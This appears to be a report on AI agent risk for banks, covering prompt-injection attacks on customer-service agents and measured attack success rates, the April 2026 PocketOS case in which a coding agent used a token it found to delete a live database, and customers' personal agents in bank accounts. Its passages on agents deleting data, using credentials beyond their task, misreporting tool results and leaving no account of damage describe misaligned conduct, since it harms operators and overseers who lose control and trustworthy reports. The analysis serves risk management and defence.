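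An agent that talks directly to customers always meets two of the conditions, because the customer's message is outside text and the agent's reply can carry data out. In August 2025, the security researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat demonstrated the risk with a customer-service agent built in Copilot Studio and modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey used. Sharbat sent the agent a series of emails, and it emailed back the contents of a customer database, SC Media reports. No employee had to do anything. The bank can only limit the private data that such an agent can read, preferably to the records of the customer who is asking.

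The three conditions cover theft but not every harm from prompt injection. To get someone's order cancelled, an attacker needs only an agent that has permission to cancel orders and a way to give it text to read. Excessive permissions can cause harm even without an attacker, as happened in April 2026 when an agent deleted customer records at the software company PocketOS.

### Emails from the company's own address

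Limiting an agent to one customer's records works only if the company knows which customer is asking. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, showed in 2026 that some companies' chatbots did not properly check customers' identities. De Ceukelaire presented the findings at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, and earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from companies that pay researchers to report flaws.

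Many chatbots can email customers a copy of their conversation. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes a chatbot that an outsider could use to send someone else a deceptive message from the company's real support address. People often decide whether to trust an email by checking the sender's address, which in this case was genuine. Some chatbots could also look up or change accounts. With those, the same failure to identify the person writing to the chatbot could expose a customer's data or let a stranger act in the customer's name.

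Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, distinguishes prompt injection from a failure to verify who is asking. Even a chatbot that never mistook information for a command could send an email or reveal a bill to the wrong person without that verification. Heaton advises companies to list every action their chatbot can take and to require a second check, ideally by a person, before it moves money or data.

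Ayoub and De Ceukelaire are less confident in human checks, because attackers can also deceive the person who approves the action. In some of their examples, the employee and the agent saw different versions of the same email. An employee who saw only a harmless request could approve an action without knowing what had prompted it. A reviewer therefore needs to see the exact action the agent will take and confirm the request with the customer through contact details already on file.

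The payments show that companies accepted at least some of these flaws as real, but not how common such flaws are, because researchers are paid only when they find a weakness.

### How often attacks succeed

How often attacks succeed varies widely by model. The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

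Laboratories also publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's July system card, which reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, the attack success rate was 3.7% for the model alone and zero across 129 scenarios once Anthropic added two safeguards. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions.

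Zero is an impressive result, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. A perfect score on Sierra's 97 banking tasks likewise doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero. Real attackers will also try attacks that the testers did not.

In OpenAI's August tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in material the agent reads succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on average, and attacks typed directly by a user succeeded in about 0.05%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that these are shares of attempted attacks, not the probability that a company suffers a breach. By September, OpenAI described its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol. VentureBeat compared the laboratories' disclosures in June and found that they use different tests, so a gap of one or two percentage points between two companies' models means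 little.

#### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table compares this formula with Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, with p = 4.7% |
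|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The attempts were clearly not independent, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others, as with the tasks in Sierra's banking test. Still, although fewer than 5% of first attempts succeeded, a breach was probable within 100 attempts.

Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 78.6% rate only to 57.1%. Newer models do much better.

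Attackers can easily make many attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, in which 464 participants tried to take over agents through outside text without the user noticing. The participants made more than 272,000 attempts, almost 600 each on average, and succeeded against all 13 models at least once.

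SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks succeeded more often against 12 of 15 models when attackers adapted over several messages. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. The attackers in Cisco's tests conversed with the models, but an attacker using a web form may never see a reply and so would adapt more slowly.

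An attacker can also spread the attempts over many companies. If someone submitted 15 forms to each of 1,000 companies, and the 2.3% rate held for each company, about 23 would suffer a breach. The number could be far from 23 if the companies used the same product, because text that worked against one would probably work against most of the others.

Companies can make attacks harder by limiting how many forms one person can submit, shortening the text fields and investigating failed attacks. These measures are worthwhile, but they slow attackers without removing any of the three conditions.

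### Errors that an opponent chooses

Traditional model risk management mostly assumes that nobody is deliberately causing the model's errors. If a credit scorecard badly misjudges one applicant in 1,000, a lender with 10,000 applications can expect about ten such errors. Applicants sometimes lie about their income, and fraud models have always faced people trying to evade them. But most borrowers don't know where a scorecard is weak, and they can't apply thousands of times to find out.

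An attacker who finds a message that works can send it repeatedly. Last month's error rate on ordinary cases is then a poor predictor of next month's, because the attacker has changed which cases the agent receives. Back-testing can't reveal this in advance, since the old cases may not include any attacks.

The earlier formula for the number of customers affected also fails here. Suppose an attacker sends a bank's agent 100 messages a day for 14 days, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. Multiplying these figures gives 0.14 customers. But if the attempts are independent, there is a 13% chance that at least one succeeds. A single success could expose 200,000 customers if the agent can read all their records, but only one if its credentials cover one customer's record at a time.

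A bank should therefore assume that an attack on an agent will eventually succeed, and rate the agent by what the attacker could then read, change or send. Banks have made a similar argument against letting customers' own agents into their accounts. Lower attack rates still help because they give a bank more time to notice an attack, but they don't reduce the number of records a successful attacker can reach.

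## The PocketOS deletion of customer records, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments, vehicles and customer records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. No attacker had misled the agent, and its task had nothing to do with customer records.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is the programming tool whose support bot had invented a login policy a year earlier. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the first account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which blamed both Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

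### From a test environment to the live data

According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage on Railway's servers) instead of asking for help.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent one command containing the token and the identifier of a volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Railway's system checked the token and deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too.

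Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the command and its immediate effect, but disagree about the token and the backups. Crane says Railway's customers could not limit a token, so every token had full authority. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but Crane's had the widest scope because the set-up process made that the easiest choice.

Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there. If PocketOS's domains belonged to the same project as its live database, a token for that project might still have been able to delete the volume. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* describes creating a project token to check and never getting an option to restrict it.

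Crane says the backups were in the same volume as the data, and quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. PocketOS could not restore either kind itself, so the distinction was of little use to it that weekend.

### A Saturday without bookings

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although PocketOS's payment provider was still billing them.

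On Monday, April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back. The lasting loss was therefore small, but the rental firms had needed their records on Saturday.

Railway then changed its system so that a volume deleted by command stays recoverable for 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make the scope of each token clearer.

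### Five causes and the checks that would have found them

The deletion had five causes, and banks already have disciplines for dealing with each. In the table, "resilience" means a firm's ability to keep a service running or restore it after a failure.

| Cause | Discipline | A check that would have found it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | Model validation | Give the agent a broken login in a test and see what it does |
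| Only written rules stood against destructive commands | Access control | Try a forbidden command and see whether anything blocks it |
| A token for web domains could delete volumes | Access control | List everything each stored token can do |
| The deletion took effect at once | Resilience | Delete a test volume and try to get it back |
| The backups went with the data | Resilience | Restore the service using only copies kept elsewhere |

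Fixing any of the last three causes would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller, while better behaviour by the agent would only have made the deletion less likely. A token that could change only domains would have stopped the command. A delay would have let PocketOS cancel it, and a copy from the previous night would have limited the gap in the bookings to about a day. A model risk team would normally look only at the first row, which covers the agent's behaviour.

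#### What tests of the model had already found

Anthropic had seen this kind of behaviour in tests before the incident. The American Bazaar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without approval in testing, and had found and used other people's access tokens. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises Anthropic for listing such behaviour without investigating what in the model's training caused it.

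Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, included tests of destructive actions on live systems. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the failure rate was 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In a harder test, where testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, Opus 4.6 acted destructively 40% to 48% of the time and Mythos Preview 18% to 25%.

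Validation could therefore have warned PocketOS about the model, and a newer model would probably have been safer. But even if an agent had only a 0.8% chance of acting destructively in each situation like those in the first test, it would have a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 100 such situations, assuming independent failures. Anthropic says its later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively.

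#### Rules that nothing enforced

Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's maker had added its own. The rule the agent later quoted prohibits destructive "git commands" (git is a tool for managing versions of code) unless the user asks for them. The command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so an agent could have followed that rule and still deleted the database.

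A better-worded rule would still not have removed the system's ability to delete the records. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when insurers can cover losses caused by AI, argues that a written rule is not a boundary if the system's tools or credentials still allow the prohibited action. Its scoring scheme gives a low mark for control to a firm that relies on instructions alone.

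*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two similar incidents. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a live database together with its automatic backups. In both cases, as at PocketOS, instructions did not prevent the deletion, and the data was recovered from somewhere the agent could not reach. These three publicised failures don't show how often instructions fail, because people rarely report the times they work.

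#### A token with more authority than its purpose

Least privilege is harder to apply when an agent can find other people's credentials. Kaya and colleagues tested this with small language models that ran on a laptop. They built an imitation shop, restricted the agents' own logins to its database, and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents came across the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those (23%), mostly after the database had rejected a request. Two of the four models accounted for all 24 cases. Larger models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that restricting an agent's own login is not enough if the agent can find a more powerful one.

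Even without a stray password, restrictions help only if they cover the operation that does the damage. On the Valkey database system, agents permanently destroyed original records in 11.1% of trials with the default login and in none with a restricted one, because most of the losses came from a command that empties a whole database. On PostgreSQL, the rate was 4.9% with both logins, because the restricted one still allowed agents to delete individual rows. In some trials where the agent's task was to free disk space, PostgreSQL blocked it from emptying or removing a table, and the agent deleted rows from that table instead.

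#### What a 48-hour delay can and cannot do

Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes that people deleted through its website. The agent instead used a command for programs, and a Railway employee explains in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that this command had no such delay.

Delaying a deletion is a better safeguard against agents than an ordinary confirmation step, because an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. That kind of confirmation is safer for rare deletions, but the person may approve without looking closely. A delay requires little more than two days of storage, and it works even if nobody was watching when the agent acted.

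Somebody still has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A missing live database is obvious within minutes, but a missing archive of old complaints may not be.

Railway's delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, described losing bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The volume was intact, so Railway had no deletion to cancel. According to the accepted answer, Railway could not reverse the command without a backup the customer had made.

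Some database systems have built-in protections against deletion. Cassandra saves a copy before anyone empties or removes a table, and in Kaya and colleagues' trials with default settings, it had no permanent losses in 432 attempts. MySQL had permanent losses in 15% of attempts. ClickHouse lets users restore a removed table, but by default only for eight minutes. These protections do not help when an agent overwrites a correct address with a wrong one.

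#### Backups the agent could reach

Kaya and colleagues also used scripts, without any AI, to run a set of typical mistakes on four database systems. Most of the mistakes permanently destroyed protected records when nothing had been done to prepare, but none did when the systems had the minimum backup their makers recommend. The researchers had made those backups just before the mistakes, so they had no newer records to lose, whereas PocketOS had three months of records newer than its backup.

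A backup also needs to be stored where the agent cannot delete it. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses under default settings, the agents destroyed only a backup copy of the orders. Usually they were following instructions. One task was to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. Another was to free disk space, and deleting a second copy of the orders looked like an easy way to do it.

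### How much the agent's "confession" proves

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Many headlines called this answer a confession.

The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it ran the command. A language model generates such an answer from the text in its context, including the commands it has run and the question it was asked. It may have little access to the computation that produced the command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots, so a contrite answer to an accusing question is unsurprising.

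The same model sometimes misreported much simpler things. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem, and the model claimed the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. The researchers traced this to an answer the model had worked out before calling the tool. In Kaya and colleagues' trials, agents that had caused damage left no usable account of it at least 20% of the time, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting.

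Parts of the confession can be checked without relying on the agent's word. Railway received the command, and the conversation would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion. But only the agent's word supports the claim that it mistook the live volume for a test one. Futurism also warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The right remedy depends on whether that claim is true, because clearer labels on live volumes would help an agent that confused the two, but not one that never considered the difference.

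### Was PocketOS at fault?

Some social media users thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age.

The critics have a good case. PocketOS left a working token where the agent could read it, and its newest independent backup was three months old. Railway had documented that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. Crane's reply does not answer these criticisms, because an agent that can read a file can use any token in it.

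But Crane says the set-up process gave no warning that a token for domains could delete a database, and Railway accepts that the process was unclear. Railway could also fix the problem far more easily than its customers could. It has about three million users, according to Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), and one change to its deletion command protected all of them. Otherwise, each would have had to discover the danger alone. In the same interview, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that an AI system maintaining live infrastructure without safe copies to work on would eventually delete the database.

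### Hsu's case for accident reports

Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, argues in *9 seconds* that looking for someone to blame makes it harder to learn from such incidents. He wants investigations like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines US transport accidents. After a 1974 airliner crash killed 92 people, the board looked beyond the pilot and the air traffic controllers to the wider system they worked in. Hsu suggests starting with common reporting practices among AI companies. Regulators could later expect independent reviews of severe incidents, and permanent investigating bodies might follow.

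Hsu drafted a sample report on PocketOS with the help of two AI models. It concludes that the danger existed before the agent did, since a person or an ordinary program with the same token could have sent the same command. The agent made the deletion happen faster and without any connection to what a person had asked for.

Public records support Hsu's case. The report on file in the AI Incident Database entry *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) is a news article with the wrong date and a prediction that recovery would take weeks. The entry in the OECD's international monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is an AI-generated summary.

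Hsu's own reconstruction, an animated replay, shows why investigators need access to the logs. In it, the agent reports that its task is complete, and the harm is discovered 16 hours later. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If he was counting from the deletion, the replay is wrong, but public sources alone don't establish whether he was.

### Rating an agent by what it can reach

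Hsu's second proposal concerns how bank supervisors oversee outside suppliers. If a bank's agent deleted a database as PocketOS's did, examiners following current guidance would look at the company that sold the coding tool. Hsu thinks they should instead ask what authority the agent had inside the bank. Hsu would sort agents into tiers of autonomy, modelled on the six levels of driving automation, regardless of whether a supplier calls its product a chatbot or a copilot.

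According to Hsu, PocketOS thought it had a Tier 3 agent, a development assistant that could act only outside the live system, but the agent was actually in Tier 4 or 5 because it could obtain a credential that worked on live data. Hsu wants banks to use an agent's actual tier, taking into account what the agent could do if something foreseeable went wrong.

"Autonomy" is a slightly misleading name for this. If the token had only allowed changes to web domains, the agent could still have acted without approval, but it could not have deleted the database. A rating therefore needs to cover what an agent can reach as well as how independently it acts.

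An agent's assigned task, such as routine work in a test environment or paying small refunds, can sound harmless, but it is a poor guide to what the agent can reach. To find out, the bank has to list the agent's own permissions and those of every credential in the files and settings the agent can read. Some of those credentials may give access to more credentials, so the bank has to keep searching until it finds no new ones.

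Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a newer Railway service, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's computer. The user chooses which projects the agent can access. Using this service would have removed the token the agent found, but Railway's set-up page still shows an agent "signed in as you". An administrator's agent could therefore reach much more than a trainee's, even if both had the same task.

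The rating can also go out of date without any change to the agent. PocketOS's agent became able to delete the live database when someone saved a token, meant for managing web domains, in a file the agent could read.

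## Customers' own agents inside bank accounts, October 2026

PocketOS had chosen the agent that deleted its database, but banks also have to deal with agents that their customers choose. On October 22, 2026, the news site Axios reported that large US banks were detecting personal AI agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts.

Personal agents do tasks for their users, such as cancelling subscriptions or paying by card. According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), Meta's agent, Muse, topped the app download charts in September, and OpenAI released its own, Dots, a few weeks later. Some customers gave agents like these their online banking passwords.

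### What the reports established

Customers almost certainly share passwords with agents, and banks try to stop this. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab have said publicly that they block outside agents. It also reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that major banks were doing so.

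Axios relied on unnamed sources for its claim that some agents went beyond their users' instructions. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills said there was evidence that "appeared to look like" agents taking unauthorised actions. In one example, an agent called a bank to complain without first consulting the account holder. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claim about unauthorised actions came from Axios, while Reuters confirmed only the blocking.

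Even the banks may not know what these users asked for, because the instructions are in a conversation with another company's product. A customer who told an agent to "sort out this late fee" may have authorised a phone call without expecting one. To show that an agent exceeded its instructions, someone would have to compare the conversation with a log of the agent's actions, and the press reports include neither. Mills said the agents were largely following instructions, so The New Republic's headline, *AI Bots Are Accessing People’s Bank Accounts Unprompted*, overstates the evidence.

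The reports did not establish any financial losses, as Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* points out.

It is also unclear how common the problem is, because a firm can count only the agents it recognises, and an agent with a customer's password is hard to recognise. Schwab blocks agents that try to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week, according to the law firm Hunton's update *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, receives a daily count and said "it's not many", as quoted in Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no unauthorised agents.

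### Shared passwords and delegated connections

When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's system accepts the password and lets the agent into the account. Hunton explains that the agent then has all of the customer's permissions, with no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. If the customer changes the address on the account in the morning and the agent changes it back in the afternoon, the bank's log could show two changes by the customer.

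A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents. The banks probably rely on signs such as an unfamiliar device or unusually fast clicking. But a bank can recognise that software is at work without knowing what the customer wanted. According to Mother Jones, one senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue.

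With a delegated connection, the customer approves a particular app, and the bank gives that app its own credential instead of the customer's password. The bank can see which app is making a request, restrict what it can do, and cut it off without affecting anything else. To cut off an app that uses a shared password, the customer would have to change the password, which also locks out any other service that uses it. In September, Chase began introducing a page where customers can see the apps connected to their accounts, choose which accounts each app can reach and for how long, and unlink them.

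Many apps connect through a data-sharing company such as Plaid. Mother Jones reports that customers either approve the access on their bank's site or give Plaid their bank login. A bank therefore needs to know which method a company uses before it treats the connection as delegated.

Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal to companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would make legitimate agents easier to recognise, but a fraudster's agent could omit the signal. The protocol also wouldn't restrict what an agent can do after logging in.

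### Read-only and write access

An agent with read-only access can look at balances and transactions but can't change anything. It could tell a customer that they spend too much on restaurants, for example, but it couldn't move money into savings. An agent with write access can also make payments or change account details.

| Access | What the agent can do | How to stop it | What can still go wrong |
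|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's password | Almost anything the customer can do online | The bank blocks the login, or the customer changes the password | Wrong payments, changed details, a leaked password |
| Read-only connection | See balances and transactions | The customer or bank ends the connection | Leaked data, bad advice |
| Connection with limited write access | Make payments up to a limit | The customer or bank lowers the limit or ends the connection | Wrong payments up to the limit |

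Read-only access is much safer for the customer's money, but it doesn't protect the customer's privacy. A personal agent that reads bank records, opens emails from strangers and can send messages meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

A read-only connection also doesn't stop an agent from making changes through other channels. An agent that can see a fee but can't dispute it online could still phone the bank. If the employee who answers accepts the caller as the customer, the agent gains the write access that the bank denied it online.

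Schwab is developing connections for outside agents using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to other software. IBTimes UK explains that the protocol can carry commands that make changes as well as ones that read data, so keeping an agent's access read-only would depend on the permissions Schwab sets.

Some firms give customers' agents limited write access. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes agent accounts at the broker Robinhood that keep the agent's funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, though the customer bears the risk. If a customer puts $300 in such an account and the agent can't borrow or reach other funds, a misread instruction can cost the customer at most $300.

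Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). If the bank asks for approval by emailing a confirmation code, an agent that can read the customer's email can approve its own payment.

### The case for keeping agents out

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13 that letting in just any outside agent would be "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Citi also bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions. Both banks still allow some read-only access through data-sharing companies. Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk but reserves the right to block them.

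The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, opposes giving agents access to accounts for now because it says risk management for them is not "sufficiently developed". It warns in a November post, quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, that a fraudster could use prompt injection to empty an account, and calls agents' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough".

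Gray Swan's results support this argument when an agent has write access. Attackers sometimes succeeded against even the most resistant model, and a customer can choose an agent that runs on a much less resistant one. A bank can't prevent that choice, or test or update the agent. The argument is weaker against read-only access, because a fraudster can't empty an account through a connection that only reads it.

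In a post on X, David Sacks, whom CBS News identifies as the White House AI czar, objected to grouping agents that customers had authorised with rogue agents that could amount to cyberattacks. He said most of the reported activity came from authorised agents, and argued that using a customer's login might break a bank's terms but was not an attack.

Sacks wants banks to support agents that act for their users. Blaze Media (2026) quotes the example of American Express, whose connection to Muse lets users grant, limit and revoke access. Sacks called read-only access a sensible interim step and said full write access with a customer's credentials needs more caution.

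This usefully corrects talk of an invasion, but it leaves out agents that have permission to enter an account and then do something the customer didn't want. The agent that reportedly phoned in a complaint may have been one of these. Proof that the customer shared the password is weak evidence that the customer wanted what such an agent did.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and agents could move that money to wherever it earns most. If the banks had to pay 3% to keep it, that would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings, according to The Paypers. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money so that it earns more.

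This gives banks a reason to be slow to offer safe write access, even if the security concerns are valid, and JPMorgan has set no timeline for it. A ban may also push some determined customers back to sharing passwords, the method that gives a bank the least control.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly, according to the text published by GovInfo. Who pays for an agent's mistaken transfer therefore depends largely on whether the transfer counts as unauthorised.

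The detailed rules are in Regulation E, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its *§ 1005.2 Definitions* says a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. For example, a customer who gives a relative their card and PIN is fully liable if the relative takes more than the customer allowed.

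Suppose a customer gives an agent a bank password to pay a $200 bill, and the agent sends $2,000 to a stranger. If the rule applies to agents as it does to relatives, the customer bears the loss. If the customer then tells the bank that the agent no longer has authority, and the agent sends another $2,000 the next day, the customer has a good claim to recover the second payment.

An AI agent is not a person under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation, but this probably doesn't help a customer dispute a transfer the agent made. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person who made the transfer, the customer gave that company the password. If the agent is merely the customer's tool, the customer initiated the transfer. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (Tang, 2026) calls the question between customers and banks "largely settled", with customers responsible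 for what follows once they hand over their credentials.

Since October, banks have written this responsibility into their terms, and sometimes gone further. Under Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on November 24, the bank may treat an agent's requests "as if they came directly from you" (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). JPMorgan has adopted a similar rule. Hunton says it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives October 27, 2026. PNC and Citizens have followed, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

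Citi's terms also say that if a customer gives a password to an AI service and someone else gets hold of it, Citi may treat that person's actions as authorised, subject to applicable law. Under federal law, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if a hacker makes it with account details stolen from a company the customer had shared them with. The CFPB adds that a contract can't waive customers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and that carelessness doesn't increase their liability.

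Customers who share their passwords with an AI agent probably can't expect their bank to repay them when the agent makes a mistake, but they may have a strong claim when a thief steals the password from the agent's provider. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* therefore goes too far in suggesting that customers who share their passwords can't expect repayment.

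Prompt injection is harder to classify. The attacker gets the agent to make the payment without needing the password. The customer could call this fraud by a stranger, while the bank could reply that the transfer came from an agent the customer had given access to the account. The CFPB's examples don't settle this, because they involve a criminal who obtains the customer's account details, card or phone.

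A customer can dispute a credit card charge for goods that don't arrive as agreed, and Tang expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. A wire transfer generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the payment.

A customer who can't recover money from the bank might try the agent's provider instead. Tang considers this the unsettled part of the law, since the result would depend on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI creators should be liable for what they build. But when a senator asked in November who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position.

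New rules on sharing bank data may help decide which connections agents can use. In 2024, the CFPB required banks to share customers' data with third parties they authorise, but a court blocked enforcement. The agency sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026. According to Hunton, the open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative.

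### Listing access routes

A list of the models a bank owns would not include any of these agents. Muse can change an address in a bank's records even though the bank didn't build, buy or approve it. The bank also can't keep a reliable list of outside agents by name, because customers can adopt a new one overnight, and an agent that logs in with a password may not identify itself.

The bank does control the routes into its records, so it can list those instead. They include the website login, the mobile app, each data-sharing connection and the call centre. For each route, the inventory can record what someone using it can read and change, how the bank checks who is asking, what limits the software enforces, and how quickly staff can cut off access.

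A bank may overlook its call centre because it isn't a computer system. The call centre's entry might note that callers can dispute fees and change phone numbers, that employees identify them with questions an agent could answer from the customer's files, and that nobody checks whether the caller is human. The bank could then require the customer to confirm a new phone number in the app, using a step the agent can't complete.

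Banks can test a route without testing every agent that might use it. Staff could open a test account, give its password to several popular agents, and ask them to move money or change the address. If the bank's policy is to block agents, staff can count how many get through. If the policy allows payments up to a limit, they can check that the limit holds.

Logs should also record, wherever possible, which system made each change. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association have asked for technical guides to help institutions determine which automated system is acting, what it may do and what records exist, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*. Until such guides exist, banks can get some of this information from customers. Hunton suggests that when a customer withdraws an agent's access, staff should record the agent's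 name and provider.

Those names would help a bank find errors that many customers share. Chase has more than 87 million consumer customers. If one in 1,000 gave the same agent their password, a faulty update by the agent's provider could affect 87,000 accounts. In the bank's records, those changes could look like 87,000 separate decisions by customers.

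## A 2026 proposal for validating agents by capability

Banks can't test every agent their customers choose, and testing their own is getting harder as the number grows. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables, two with banks and one with insurers, on what was slowing AI adoption. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that several participants said traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable in its current form" as generative AI and agents spread. It also reports that tracing how a model turns inputs into outputs no longer worked well for complex AI, and that agents were challenging the idea of a human in the loop.

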